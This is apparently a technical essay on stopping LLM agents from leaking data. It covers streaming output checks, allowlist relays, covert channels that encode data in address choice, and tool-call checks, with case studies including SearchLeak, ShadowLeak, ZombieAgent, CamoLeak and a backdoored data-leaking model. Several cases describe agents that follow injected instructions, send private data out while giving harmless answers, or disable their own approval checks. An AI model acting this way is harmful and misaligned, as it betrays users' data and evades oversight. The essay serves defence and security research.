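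Most of the delay comes before the first chunk. The model generates the second chunk while the user reads the first. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words, which take more than half a minute to read, so at 50 tokens a second the second chunk will be ready long before the user needs it. The full answer arrives only *c* seconds later than it would without a check. A developer can shorten the initial wait by making the first chunk smaller than the rest.

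AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says Bedrock checks each chunk before sending it by default. Developers can instead select asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and checks it in the background, but Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in that mode. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes a default that filters text before display and an asynchronous option for applications that can remove text afterwards.

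Streaming with output checks is off in NeMo until developers enable it, and it then by default shows users text before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk size of 200 tokens and says the user will already have received any text that a check blocks. Setting `stream_first` to `false` makes NeMo check text before showing it.

It is unclear how much time NVIDIA's default saves. The configuration page says NeMo collects a full chunk before sending it in either mode, so the default would save only the time the check takes. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says the user receives tokens as the model generates them, which would save the whole 4 seconds. The same article claims that checking each chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers, but later says that objectionable text may already have reached the user.

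### Patterns split between two chunks

Checking each chunk separately can also miss content that is split between two chunks. Suppose an access key has 20 characters, of which 12 fall at the end of one chunk and 8 at the start of the next. A pattern matcher that looks for all 20 will find no match in either. A classifier can miss a split sentence if its meaning depends on both halves.

NeMo reduces this risk by including the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in each check. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers 151 to 400. Any pattern of up to 51 tokens will fit within one of them. A 120-token pattern will not fit in either check if it starts between tokens 82 and 150. If all starting positions are equally likely, that happens 69 times in 200, or about 35%. The filter may still catch the pattern if it can recognise part of it, such as a standard opening line.

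The overlap also doesn't stop part of a secret from leaking. Even when NeMo checks text before sending it, it sends tokens 1 to 200 once they pass, so the user already has the first 12 characters of the access key when the second check finds it. It would be better to send only tokens 1 to 150 and hold the last 50 until the next check passes. The first text would still appear after about 4 seconds.

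For markup, a filter can use the syntax to decide what to hold. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for the Drupal website system lets text through until it finds a start marker, then holds everything until the stop marker and replaces it. If the held text exceeds a limit, 8,192 bytes by default, the filter evaluates it immediately. If the answer ends without a stop marker, the filter processes whatever remains. The same approach would keep an image's address from the browser until the application had checked it.

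Tool calls don't need to stream, because nobody reads them as they arrive. NVIDIA's experimental engine streams the answer text but holds the pieces of a tool call until the call is complete and has passed its check. By default, OpenAI runs input checks alongside the model to save time, so the model may already have run a tool by the time a check rejects the user's request. Developers can make the model wait for the check.

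### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search had a check that came too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described how an attacker could use Enterprise Search to steal an employee's data if the employee clicked a single link.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, but its query parameter, which normally contains search terms, contained the attacker's instructions. When the employee clicked, Copilot followed them as if the employee had typed them. It searched the mailbox and put an email's title into an image address in the answer.

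As a safeguard, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's output in code blocks so that the browser would display any HTML as text. But it did this only after Copilot had finished generating. Until then, the browser rendered the HTML as it arrived and requested an image as soon as Copilot had written its tag. In an answer that takes 6 seconds, an image tag completed after 1.2 seconds would give the image nearly 5 seconds to load before the safeguard ran.

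The page's CSP permitted images from Bing but not from the attacker's server. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its own server fetches that picture. The image in Copilot's answer used this feature to make Bing request an address on the attacker's server that contained the email's title. EchoLeak had bypassed Copilot's CSP in the same way, through SharePoint and Teams.

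A stolen email title can expose a security code, because some services put codes in the subject line. Varonis, a data security company, says an attacker could have reached anything the employee had access to, including email text, meeting notes and salary files. This is plausible because Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, but the attack Varonis describes in detail took only a title.

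Varonis argues that each of the three faults was necessary, which is convincing for the late safeguard and the Bing request. The link parameter was less essential, since EchoLeak delivered its instructions to Copilot by email. If Microsoft had fixed only the parameter, an attacker might still have exploited the other two faults by injecting instructions another way.

Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on June 4 and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which is medium, because the attack needed a click. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use.

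Neither account identifies which of the faults Microsoft repaired. Varonis advises developers to sanitize output when the browser renders it, not afterward. GitLab Duo, which rendered answers line by line, had a related fault a year earlier. In both products, the developers had written a sanitizer for complete answers but displayed them in pieces.

### Vendors' reasons for partial coverage

AWS says its guardrails cover the "model boundary", meaning the prompts and responses the model handles, and that tool interactions happen outside it. This is a reasonable explanation for excluding tool results, which come from other systems, but not for excluding tool arguments, which the model writes and Bedrock returns in the same message as the answer text.

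Delay is a better reason not to check tool-call arguments, at least when the check uses a model. In one of AWS's sample responses, the guardrail took 240 milliseconds. At that speed, an agent that made ten tool calls would spend 2.4 seconds checking their arguments. AWS's sample code for Strands would take longer for tools with several text arguments, because it sends each one to the guardrail separately. But many useful checks don't need a model. NVIDIA's tool-call validation runs locally with no extra model or network calls, and AWS recommends combining fast fixed rules with slower classifiers.

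Streaming checks also require more computation when the chunks are small. With NVIDIA's default settings, the checker processes 950 tokens for an 800-token answer because the chunks overlap. With the low-latency settings of 50-token chunks and a 20-token overlap, it processes 1,100 tokens in 16 checks. This could be a significant expense if the check uses a large model, but it would add very little computing time for a pattern matcher.

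Checking more fields produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless content and the errors are independent, a harmless request with ten checks has a 9.6% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Reasoning text is especially likely to cause false alarms in classifiers, because the reasoning that leads to a refusal often describes the forbidden subject. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, written for an older version of NeMo, warned that reasoning in the response could falsely trigger output checks.

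This is a good reason not to run the same classifier on every field, but it doesn't justify leaving a field unchecked. In November 2025, NVIDIA added separate handling of reasoning text to NeMo so that developers can apply different rules to reasoning and answers. An access key has the same format in both, so a pattern matcher for keys should raise few extra alarms in reasoning text. Tools can also have their own rules. For example, AWS's sample code can apply one guardrail to a web search and another to a customer database.

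## Allowed web addresses that still carry data out

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the user's browser contacted only hosts that Microsoft's content security policy permitted, yet the data reached the attacker. A list of permitted hosts controls only which server receives a request first. That server can forward the data or store it where an attacker can read it, and its domain can later change owners.

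### Hosts that pass requests on

Many ordinary web services, such as translation sites, image resizers and reverse image searches, fetch an address that a visitor gives them. An attacker can use any of them as a relay. The model writes an address on the permitted host and includes, as a parameter, a second address that points to the attacker's server and contains the private data. The browser checks the first host against the chat page's CSP and sends the request. The permitted host's server then fetches the second address, and the CSP cannot block that fetch because the browser doesn't make it. Teams was the relay in EchoLeak, and Bing was the relay in SearchLeak.

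A redirect is easier to stop because the permitted host replies with another address, which the client can check before making the second request. Browsers do this for images by comparing the redirected host with the CSP. Server-side programs that fetch pages often follow redirects automatically, so their developers have to add the check. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason for not relying on a list of trusted sites.

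A CSP entry can specify a path as well as a host, so a policy can allow images from a folder of logos but not from a search function on the same host. However, browsers ignore the query part of an address when they apply the policy, so a developer who permits a function that fetches other addresses can't use the CSP to restrict what it fetches. Putting the images an application needs on a host that only serves stored files is safer.

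### Hosts that accept uploads into anyone's account

*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report by Oasis Security, described an upload to a permitted host that belonged to the model's own provider, Anthropic. Claude can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox could reach only a few hosts, for installing software packages, reporting usage and contacting Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models.

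Anthropic's API also stores files, and the access key sent with an upload determines which account receives the file. Luz put the attacker's key in hidden instructions. Claude then searched the user's earlier conversations, wrote a sensitive passage to a file and uploaded the file to the attacker's account through an approved host.

Luz had first considered sending the data to the API as a prompt under the attacker's key, but this would have failed because account owners can't read the prompts sent with their keys. Two functions on the same host therefore carried different risks, and a host list could not allow one and block the other. Luz gives the file store's limit as 500 MB per file, whereas a web address usually holds a few thousand characters at most.

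Johann Rehberger had reported the same path on October 25, 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then confirmed on October 30 that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one. PromptArmor later demonstrated the upload in Claude Cowork, which works on files in a folder the user has connected.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic has fixed the upload path. When Luz published in March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw and was still working on the other two, the upload path and an open redirect on its website. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a shorter account updated on May 27, gives the same status. Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, a later, undated report, states that Anthropic has addressed the delivery method that used the redirect, but still describes the upload path as working.

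Rehberger proposed restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. An ordinary host filter can't do this, because the host name is the same for every account and the key that identifies the account is inside an encrypted request. A proxy outside the sandbox could remove any key that the code supplies and add the user's own. Rehberger also thinks other hosts on the default list may allow similar attacks. Developers should check every permitted host on which a stranger can open an account and receive data.

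### Domains that change hands

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. In an attack called ForcedLeak, Noma Security submitted hidden instructions through a public web form that creates sales leads. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image.

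Salesforce's CSP, which should have blocked the image, still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it (Willison, 2025). They paid $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that Noma considered this step essential because exfiltration "would have been impossible" without a way around the policy.

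Noma reported the vulnerability on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce introduced new controls on September 8, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

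The policy became unsafe without anyone changing it, so a review of configuration changes would have found nothing. A developer can record an owner and a purpose for every entry, remove entries that no page uses, and regularly check who holds each domain and when its registration expires. Subdomains need the same attention, because if a company closes a site at a cloud provider but leaves its domain record pointing there, someone else may be able to claim the name. Salesforce's new list of trusted addresses also needs this upkeep.

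### ShadowLeak and the ban on altered addresses

OpenAI has gradually moved from judging hosts to judging individual addresses. In December 2023, it began checking the addresses of images in ChatGPT's answers. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that OpenAI said on July 11, 2025 that it had improved the check. But ChatGPT's agents could also open web pages themselves.

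Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. The user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on the day's emails. Hidden instructions in one email led the agent to open a URL containing an employee's name and home address on the researchers' server.

The agent's request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser loaded nothing and the employer's network equipment had no traffic to inspect. The request also bypassed the restriction OpenAI had built for displayed images, and Radware, a security company, observed no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could request.

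In early attempts, the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. It also would not put unencoded personal data in an address. Radware then changed the wording and had the agent encode the data. After that, the attack succeeded in every repeated test, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware had seen no attacks outside research. Radware would have had little chance to see any, because the requests came from OpenAI's servers.

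OpenAI then allowed ChatGPT to open addresses only as it had received them, with nothing added or changed. This blocked the method used in ShadowLeak, regardless of the host.

### ZombieAgent and the capacity of fixed addresses

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around the new rule by encoding data in which addresses ChatGPT opened. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT found the private data and spelled it out by opening the matching addresses without altering them.

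One choice among 37 addresses carries at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. A random string of 16 characters from a 37-character set contains about 83 bits, so sending it takes 16 requests. The number of requests falls slowly as the attacker adds addresses.

| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request, at most | Requests for a random 16-character string |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 16 |
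| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 7 |

Banning changes to URLs therefore reduced the leak but did not stop it. ShadowLeak could send a name and address in one request, whereas ZombieAgent needed one per character, which is impractical for a long document but quick enough for a password.

Caching makes the simple scheme less reliable. A cache stores the response to a request and reuses it when the same address is requested again, so the attacker's server receives only the first request. If a secret contains the letter "e" twice, the server doesn't receive the second one. About 98% of random 16-character strings from this alphabet repeat at least one character. Requests can also arrive out of order. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests deliberately blocking repeated requests, by caching responses for a few minutes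 or preventing the agent from opening an address twice in a session.

An attacker can adapt the code to use each address only once. If requests arrive in order, a sequence of 16 different addresses chosen from 37 can still carry about 78 bits. If the order is also lost, the attacker learns only which addresses the agent opened, so the 37 addresses can carry at most 37 bits in the whole session.

Radware had already got around both obstacles by numbering the addresses, with a separate one for each character in each position. The order of arrival no longer mattered, and the agent never needed to open the same address twice, so a limit on repeated requests would not have stopped this version. Covering 16 positions and 37 characters takes 592 addresses.

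Limiting how many different addresses the agent may open is more dependable. Five ordered requests, each chosen from 592 addresses, carry at most 46 bits, or fewer than nine characters. Research tasks may need dozens of pages, so the developer could apply the limit only to unfamiliar sites, with one shared total so that an attacker cannot evade it by spreading requests across several domains.

Banning repeat visits to the same address restricts an agent little, though it provides only partial protection. *PatchScout* (2026) describes a research prototype that collects public web pages and never revisits an address within a run, mainly to avoid burdening websites. The paper treats web requests as safe because they are read-only. That is reasonable for a system that handles public pages, but if an agent has access to private data, a read-only request can carry that data out as easily as any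 other request.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has given it in the chat.

### OpenAI's check against a public web index

OpenAI explained the new rule in January 2026. A crawler, a program that finds web pages by following links, records public addresses in an index without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a page or loads an image automatically, the software checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent can proceed. Otherwise, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

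An address that a model has just composed from a customer's name is very unlikely to be in the index already, whatever the host. The check therefore also covers addresses on a trusted search engine that contain private data for a relay. It would have blocked the ForcedLeak image even with the expired domain on the allowlist. The check can miss uploads, because a file can be sent to an address that is already public.

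OpenAI also chose this method to reduce false alarms. A short list of approved sites would exclude much of the web, and users who see constant warnings may start clicking through them without reading. The index should produce fewer warnings, but a user who clicks through one can still send the data.

OpenAI claims that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address. It doesn't claim that an indexed page is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions, and it describes the check as one of several layers of defense.

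Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement but argues that an attacker can still send data out by choosing among indexed addresses. Anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and could extend this vocabulary to thousands of entries. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges this method in its accompanying technical paper.

The weakness matters most for short secrets. The agent can reveal whether a merger will go ahead, which is a single bit, by opening one of two ordinary pages. It can reveal a six-digit passcode with two successive choices among 1,000 indexed pages. If the agent instead read copies of the pages that OpenAI had stored earlier, the site's server would receive no request and the site's owner would learn nothing from the choice, but stored copies go out of date.

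Rehberger also objects that OpenAI's developers may not apply the check everywhere. He had earlier found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked the image check. ShadowLeak supports his concern, since Radware found no comparable restriction on the browsing tool about 18 months after OpenAI introduced one for images.

In an outside test from August 2026, reported in *The Framing Gap*, the ChatGPT product leaked a secret in none of 48 valid trials, while the model leaked it in up to 100% of trials through the API. The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the researchers don't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

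OpenAI has introduced Lockdown Mode for users who want a stricter limit. Willison (2026) quotes a description of it as a setting that restricts outbound network requests to prevent the final stage of data theft.

### The address rule in Claude's web_fetch tool

Anthropic's web_fetch tool lets Claude open a web page only if the user has entered its exact address or Claude's search tool has returned it. If malicious instructions tell Claude to add the user's details to an address and open it, the tool blocks the request even if Claude tries to comply.

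Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes a gap that Ayush Paul found in this rule. The tool also accepted links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, each leading to a page with further links. On the site, he claimed that Claude had to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Paul could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of pages Claude requested from his server.

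Each choice among 26 letters carries at most 4.7 bits, so the capacity was similar to ZombieAgent's. But Paul did not have to prepare every address in advance, because his server could generate each new page after receiving the previous request. If each address also contained all the letters chosen so far, neither caching nor a ban on repeats would have helped. OpenAI's index check would probably have stopped most of the sequence, because a crawler would not have recorded pages that did not yet exist. Paul showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to find.

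By the time Willison reported the case on July 15, 2026, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. The company paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself. The fix makes browsing less convenient because Claude can no longer move from a contents page to a chapter unless the user supplies the link or a search returns it.

| Rule | What the model can open | What can still leak |
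|---|---|---|
| Host allowlist | Any address on a permitted host | Anything that fits in the request, through a relay, an upload or an expired domain |
| ChatGPT's ban on alterations | An address exactly as received | A choice among addresses the attacker supplies |
| ChatGPT's index check | An indexed address, or one the user entered | A choice among indexed addresses |
| Claude's rule after the repair | An address the user entered or a search returned | A choice among search results |

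Claude's repaired rule is harder to exploit because an attacker has less control over search results than over a list in an email. Both companies' rules also accept addresses from the user. A developer who adopts either rule should decide whether that includes every link in a long document the user pasted into the chat, since the user may not have read them.

### Image proxies and CamoLeak

An image proxy fetches outside images for the user's browser. The application rewrites each image address to point to the proxy, so the original server doesn't receive the user's IP address or browser details, which the ChatGPhish attack collected. The page's CSP can then permit the proxy and block every other outside host.

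The proxy protects the user's connection details but not the data in the address. If it accepts any address, it is a relay that the developer has added to the allowlist. GitHub's proxy, Camo, guards against this by accepting only addresses with a valid cryptographic signature. Signing requires GitHub's secret key, so a model can't produce a valid signature for an address it generates.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how its researcher got past the signatures in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that can read a user's private code. The attack began with instructions hidden in a proposed code change. According to Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025), the attacker prepared a dictionary of Camo addresses that GitHub had already signed. Copilot could send data out by choosing from these addresses instead of creating new ones,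 much as ChatGPT did in ZombieAgent.

The signature showed that GitHub had approved the address, but not whether private data had influenced the decision to load it. Legit Security found the flaw in June 2025 and rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat altogether. MintMCP's *CamoLeak* dates the fix to August 14, nearly two months before the public disclosure. MintMCP considers the fix blunt but effective, which seems right for a coding assistant, whose users can usually do without images in the chat.

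Where users need images, the proxy can download and store every image linked in an incoming document before the model processes it. The application then lets the model's answer use only those copies. The outside server receives the same requests whatever the model writes, so its owner can't learn private data from which images the answer uses. However, the application has to download some images that nobody will see, and the sender may learn that the document has arrived.

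## Tool calls and code with network access

An image proxy and the chat page's CSP control only requests from the user's browser. When a model calls a tool, the request usually comes from the application's server or from a machine that runs the model's code, so neither control applies to it.

### From a tool call to its effect

Suppose a staff member asks the refund assistant whether a returned parcel has reached the warehouse. The assistant has a tool that opens web pages, and it uses the tool as follows:

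1. The model generates the tool's name and arguments, usually as JSON. Here the argument is the address of the courier's tracking page.
2. The application decodes the JSON and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form.
3. If the tool needs approval, the application asks the user and waits.
4. The application builds the request and adds anything the model doesn't supply, such as an access key.
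5. The application sends the request to the courier's server.
6. The application adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes "The parcel arrived on Tuesday."

Suppose the customer's email contained a prompt injection, and the model also opened a URL containing the customer's bank details. The answer could still be the same sentence about the parcel, because the model writes tool-call arguments separately from the answer and need not mention every call it made. Even a perfect filter on the answer would find nothing wrong.

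The best place for a check is just before step 5, when the application has the complete request. An earlier check will miss anything the application adds later, such as default CC recipients on an email.

The check also has to run on every call. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes a safeguard against data leaks that applied only to the initial request. Varonis got past it by telling Copilot to perform each action twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

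### Where the arguments go

| Call | What can contain private data | Who receives it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | The address, headers or body | The server's owner, and anyone the server forwards it to | The destination and the data |
| Search query | The search terms | Whoever runs the search tool | The terms |
| Message | The subject, body or attachments | Every recipient | The recipients and the content |
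| Write to a shared place | A calendar event, ticket or document | Everyone who can open it | Who has access |
| Shell command | The command, or any file it reads | Any program or server the command contacts | The program, its arguments and the machine's network access |
| Database query | Values or the query itself | The database, and then the model when the results return | The account's permissions |

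A search query can leak data even without an attacker. If the model searches for a customer's name together with a medical condition, the search company receives both. Every query goes to the same host, so a host allowlist can't distinguish this search from a harmless one, and detecting the leak requires checking the search terms.

For messages, the application has to control copied recipients and attachments as well as the main recipient. A reply to everyone on a thread may reach people outside the company.

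A tool call that writes to a shared place, such as a calendar, may send nothing outside the provider's systems. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack by Miggo Security that began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarized the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

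Gemini was writing to Google's own calendar, which required no unusual web request, so network monitoring would have had little to detect. The application could instead make new events private by default and ask the user before giving anyone else access.

With shell commands and database queries, the receiving program may also execute part of an argument. To prevent this for shell commands, the application can start a fixed program directly and pass the arguments as a list, so no shell interprets special characters. Parameterized queries don't help when the model writes the whole database query, as many data-analysis assistants allow. The application should then use a database account that can read only the tables the user is entitled to see and can't call functions that contact other servers.

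### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often an agent leaks a secret through a web request while its answer looks harmless. They ran the whole experiment on local machines, using qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The agent had a secret in its input and a tool for making web requests.

In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent fetched the page automatically and added its text to the model's input. The page contained instructions to send the secret to the researchers' collection server. In the published example, the instructions presented this as a connectivity check.

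The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

The collection server received a request in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of those runs, the answer gave no sign of the leak. The server received nothing in 120 control runs with ordinary pages, so the instructions in the other pages caused the leaks.

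A request arrived in 238 of 240 runs when the model had to send the whole secret at once, and in 185 of 240 (77%) when it had to split the secret. The instructions to split it worked worst in the page description, where successes fell from 58 of 60 runs to 39.

Splitting helps an attacker because a pattern matcher can miss data sent in pieces, just as it can miss a key divided between two streamed chunks. The 77% counts a single request as a success, so it doesn't measure how often the attacker received all the pieces. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate to measure this, but they don't give one in their results section.

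Their measure of detectability has a more serious problem. They define Leak@*k* as the share of runs in which any fragment of the secret appears in the first *k* requests. For split secrets, they report 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. This is impossible, because any run with a fragment in its first request also has one in its first three.

Even the 26.3% doesn't fit the definition. Each piece is a fragment, so nearly every run in which a piece reached the server should count, which would give a figure close to 77%. The software may have counted only longer or more recognisable pieces. Splitting a key defeats a filter that looks for whole keys, but the paper's claim that splitting reduces Leak@1 by 73% needs rechecking.

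### The comparison of defences

The same study tested eight defences, each in 30 runs. For these tests, the instructions were always in the page body, the agent fetched the page directly and the model sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs with an attempted leak | Runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
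| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The warning reduced leaks, but two thirds of the attacks still worked. Adding tags to the warning lowered the number of runs that leaked from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

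The allowlist stopped every attempt, which was inevitable because Lan and colleagues had deliberately chosen a domain that no reasonable allowlist would contain. The result confirms that a fixed rule still works when the model has been fooled. They acknowledge that it provides no evidence about permitted hosts that forward requests or accept uploads.

The paper's "redirect detection" blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal", but it doesn't follow redirects. The paper's sample attack used a path containing "collect". An attacker who used an ordinary domain and a path without the blocked words would avoid the filter.

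The attempt rates for the keyword and entropy filters don't make sense as reported. Both filters examine an address after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries. But the model tried in all 30 runs with no defence, in 7 with the keyword filter, and in none with the entropy filter.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter caught only 23.3% of runs because the model sometimes encoded the secret. But an encoded secret would have passed the filter and reached the server, and the server received nothing. They also suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when the entropy filter is active, though they don't mention telling the model about the filter when they describe it. A logging fault or an unreported difference between the tests is a more likely explanation.

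The entropy filter also has a mathematical weakness, because a string's length limits its entropy. Shannon entropy measures how varied a string's characters are. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the characters are of type *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits per character. For a string of *n* characters, the maximum is log₂ *n*, reached when all the characters are different.

The filter blocks values longer than ten characters whose entropy exceeds 4.0. A value of 16 characters or fewer has an entropy of at most log₂ 16 = 4, so the filter can never block one. The example key in the paper has 20 characters, but some repeat, so its entropy is about 3.85. If the tests used that key, the filter would have let it through, and the zero in the table must have some other cause.

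A developer can make splitting harder by counting across the whole session. For example, an application could add up the characters the model has written into addresses on unfamiliar hosts and allow no more once they reach a fixed total. Four pieces of five characters would then count the same as one piece of 20. Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests in this way, but they didn't test it.

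It is unclear how far the 88.1% applies to other agents. The researchers used one small model, put the secret directly in its input and gave it a minimal system prompt. They say this setup favours the attacker, but they also call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple instructions. Commercial agents may be harder to attack, as ChatGPT's was in the early attempts at ShadowLeak.

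The finding that answers rarely reveal a leak probably applies more widely, because it depends on tool-call arguments being separate from answers. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that an answer was harmless, so the exact figure of 95% is less certain.

### Approval in coding agents

Many applications ask the user before they run a risky tool. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in eight widely used coding agents, which edit a programmer's files and run commands. Without the user's approval, the researchers could steal files from anywhere on the machine with four of the agents and run commands of their choice with five. The paper calls the agents A1 to A8 because the vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports.

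Four of the agents had a built-in tool for fetching web pages, and A4 used its tool without asking. A4's model received the contents of any files the programmer had open. A4 could also read files outside the project without asking, so a malicious web page could make it send out private keys stored elsewhere on the computer.

A1 always asked before fetching a page with its built-in tool, but it let extensions decide whether their own tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed extensions that provided tools, seven didn't ask, including a web search tool from Microsoft. A user who had seen A1 ask before fetching every page could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that it would also ask before a search.

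In some agents, the model's output could turn off the check on that output. A3 let the model fill in the field that determined whether the user had to approve a command. A1 stored its approval setting in a project file that it was allowed to edit. A3 and A8 would run a tool the user had disabled if the model named it. The application should keep approval settings and the list of enabled tools where neither the model nor its tools can change them.

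Requiring approval for web fetches also achieves little if the agent can run shell commands, since many ordinary commands can contact a server. Agents usually split a command line into separate commands and compare each with an allowlist. A5 and A6 asked the user whenever they found a special character that might join or hide commands. A1, A2, A4 and A8 missed some of these characters, and A3 and A7 didn't check for them. A4 also accepted a line if a permitted command's name appeared anywhere in it, even in a comment.

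The researchers reported 15 problems. When they published, two had been fixed and had CVE numbers, while A4's unapproved web fetch had no recorded fix. Vendors described some other behaviour as intended, arguing that the user starts the task that leads to the attack. That argument is weak when the user has only asked the agent to read a web page.

Lan and colleagues point out that asking users to approve every request removes much of the benefit of automation, and that users often can't tell whether a request is legitimate. It makes sense to reserve approval prompts for new destinations and to show the full decoded address, with the part the model wrote clearly marked.

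### Back-Reveal and the direction of a filter

Most of these attacks use malicious text to mislead an uncompromised model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies a model that an attacker has trained to leak data. The attack, Back-Reveal, assumes that the attacker publishes a specialised model and that people download it to use in their own agents.

The researchers trained three open-weight models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to respond to particular combinations of words in the user's question. For a model aimed at video streamers, these were the names of streaming programs. When the words appeared, the model called a tool that returned stored details about the user, then put those details, encoded, into a web request that looked like a search for documentation.

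The models made this pair of calls in response to more than 94% of questions containing the chosen words. When the chosen words were a combination of two or more, the models also made the calls in response to at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a user comparing models would have little reason to suspect anything. The researchers used invented user data and didn't release the models.

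Zhang and Pei also tested two guardrail products, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and the open-source LLM Guard. They placed both where the agent receives search results, to remove malicious text before the model reads it. Ordinary-looking results from the attacker's server passed NeMo in 99.2% of cases and LLM Guard in 98.8%. As configured, neither product inspected outbound requests, and the private data had already left in the request that fetched those results.

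The experiment doesn't show how well either product would have performed on the outgoing side. For instance, a well-formed web request might still pass NeMo's optional tool-call check. For both products, the version number in the paper's setup section differs from the one in its limitations section, which makes the test harder to repeat.

The attack needs no malicious instructions in the user's question or the retrieved documents, so detecting prompt injections can't prevent the first leak. Zhang and Pei recommend restricting hosts, limiting the amount of data in each tool's requests and flagging long encoded arguments. They also recommend preventing an agent from reading private memory and then contacting an arbitrary server in the same sequence. They tested none of these measures. The last measure seems the most promising, because it would work even if the filter couldn't decode the request.

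### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian's Rovo assistant searches a company's Jira tickets, Confluence documents and other connected services. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that doing so removed the search tool but not the tool that opened web addresses.

In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo collected tickets and documents, added their contents to a URL on the researchers' server, and opened the URL without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it contained suggested changes to the tickets but no evidence that Rovo had opened the URL.

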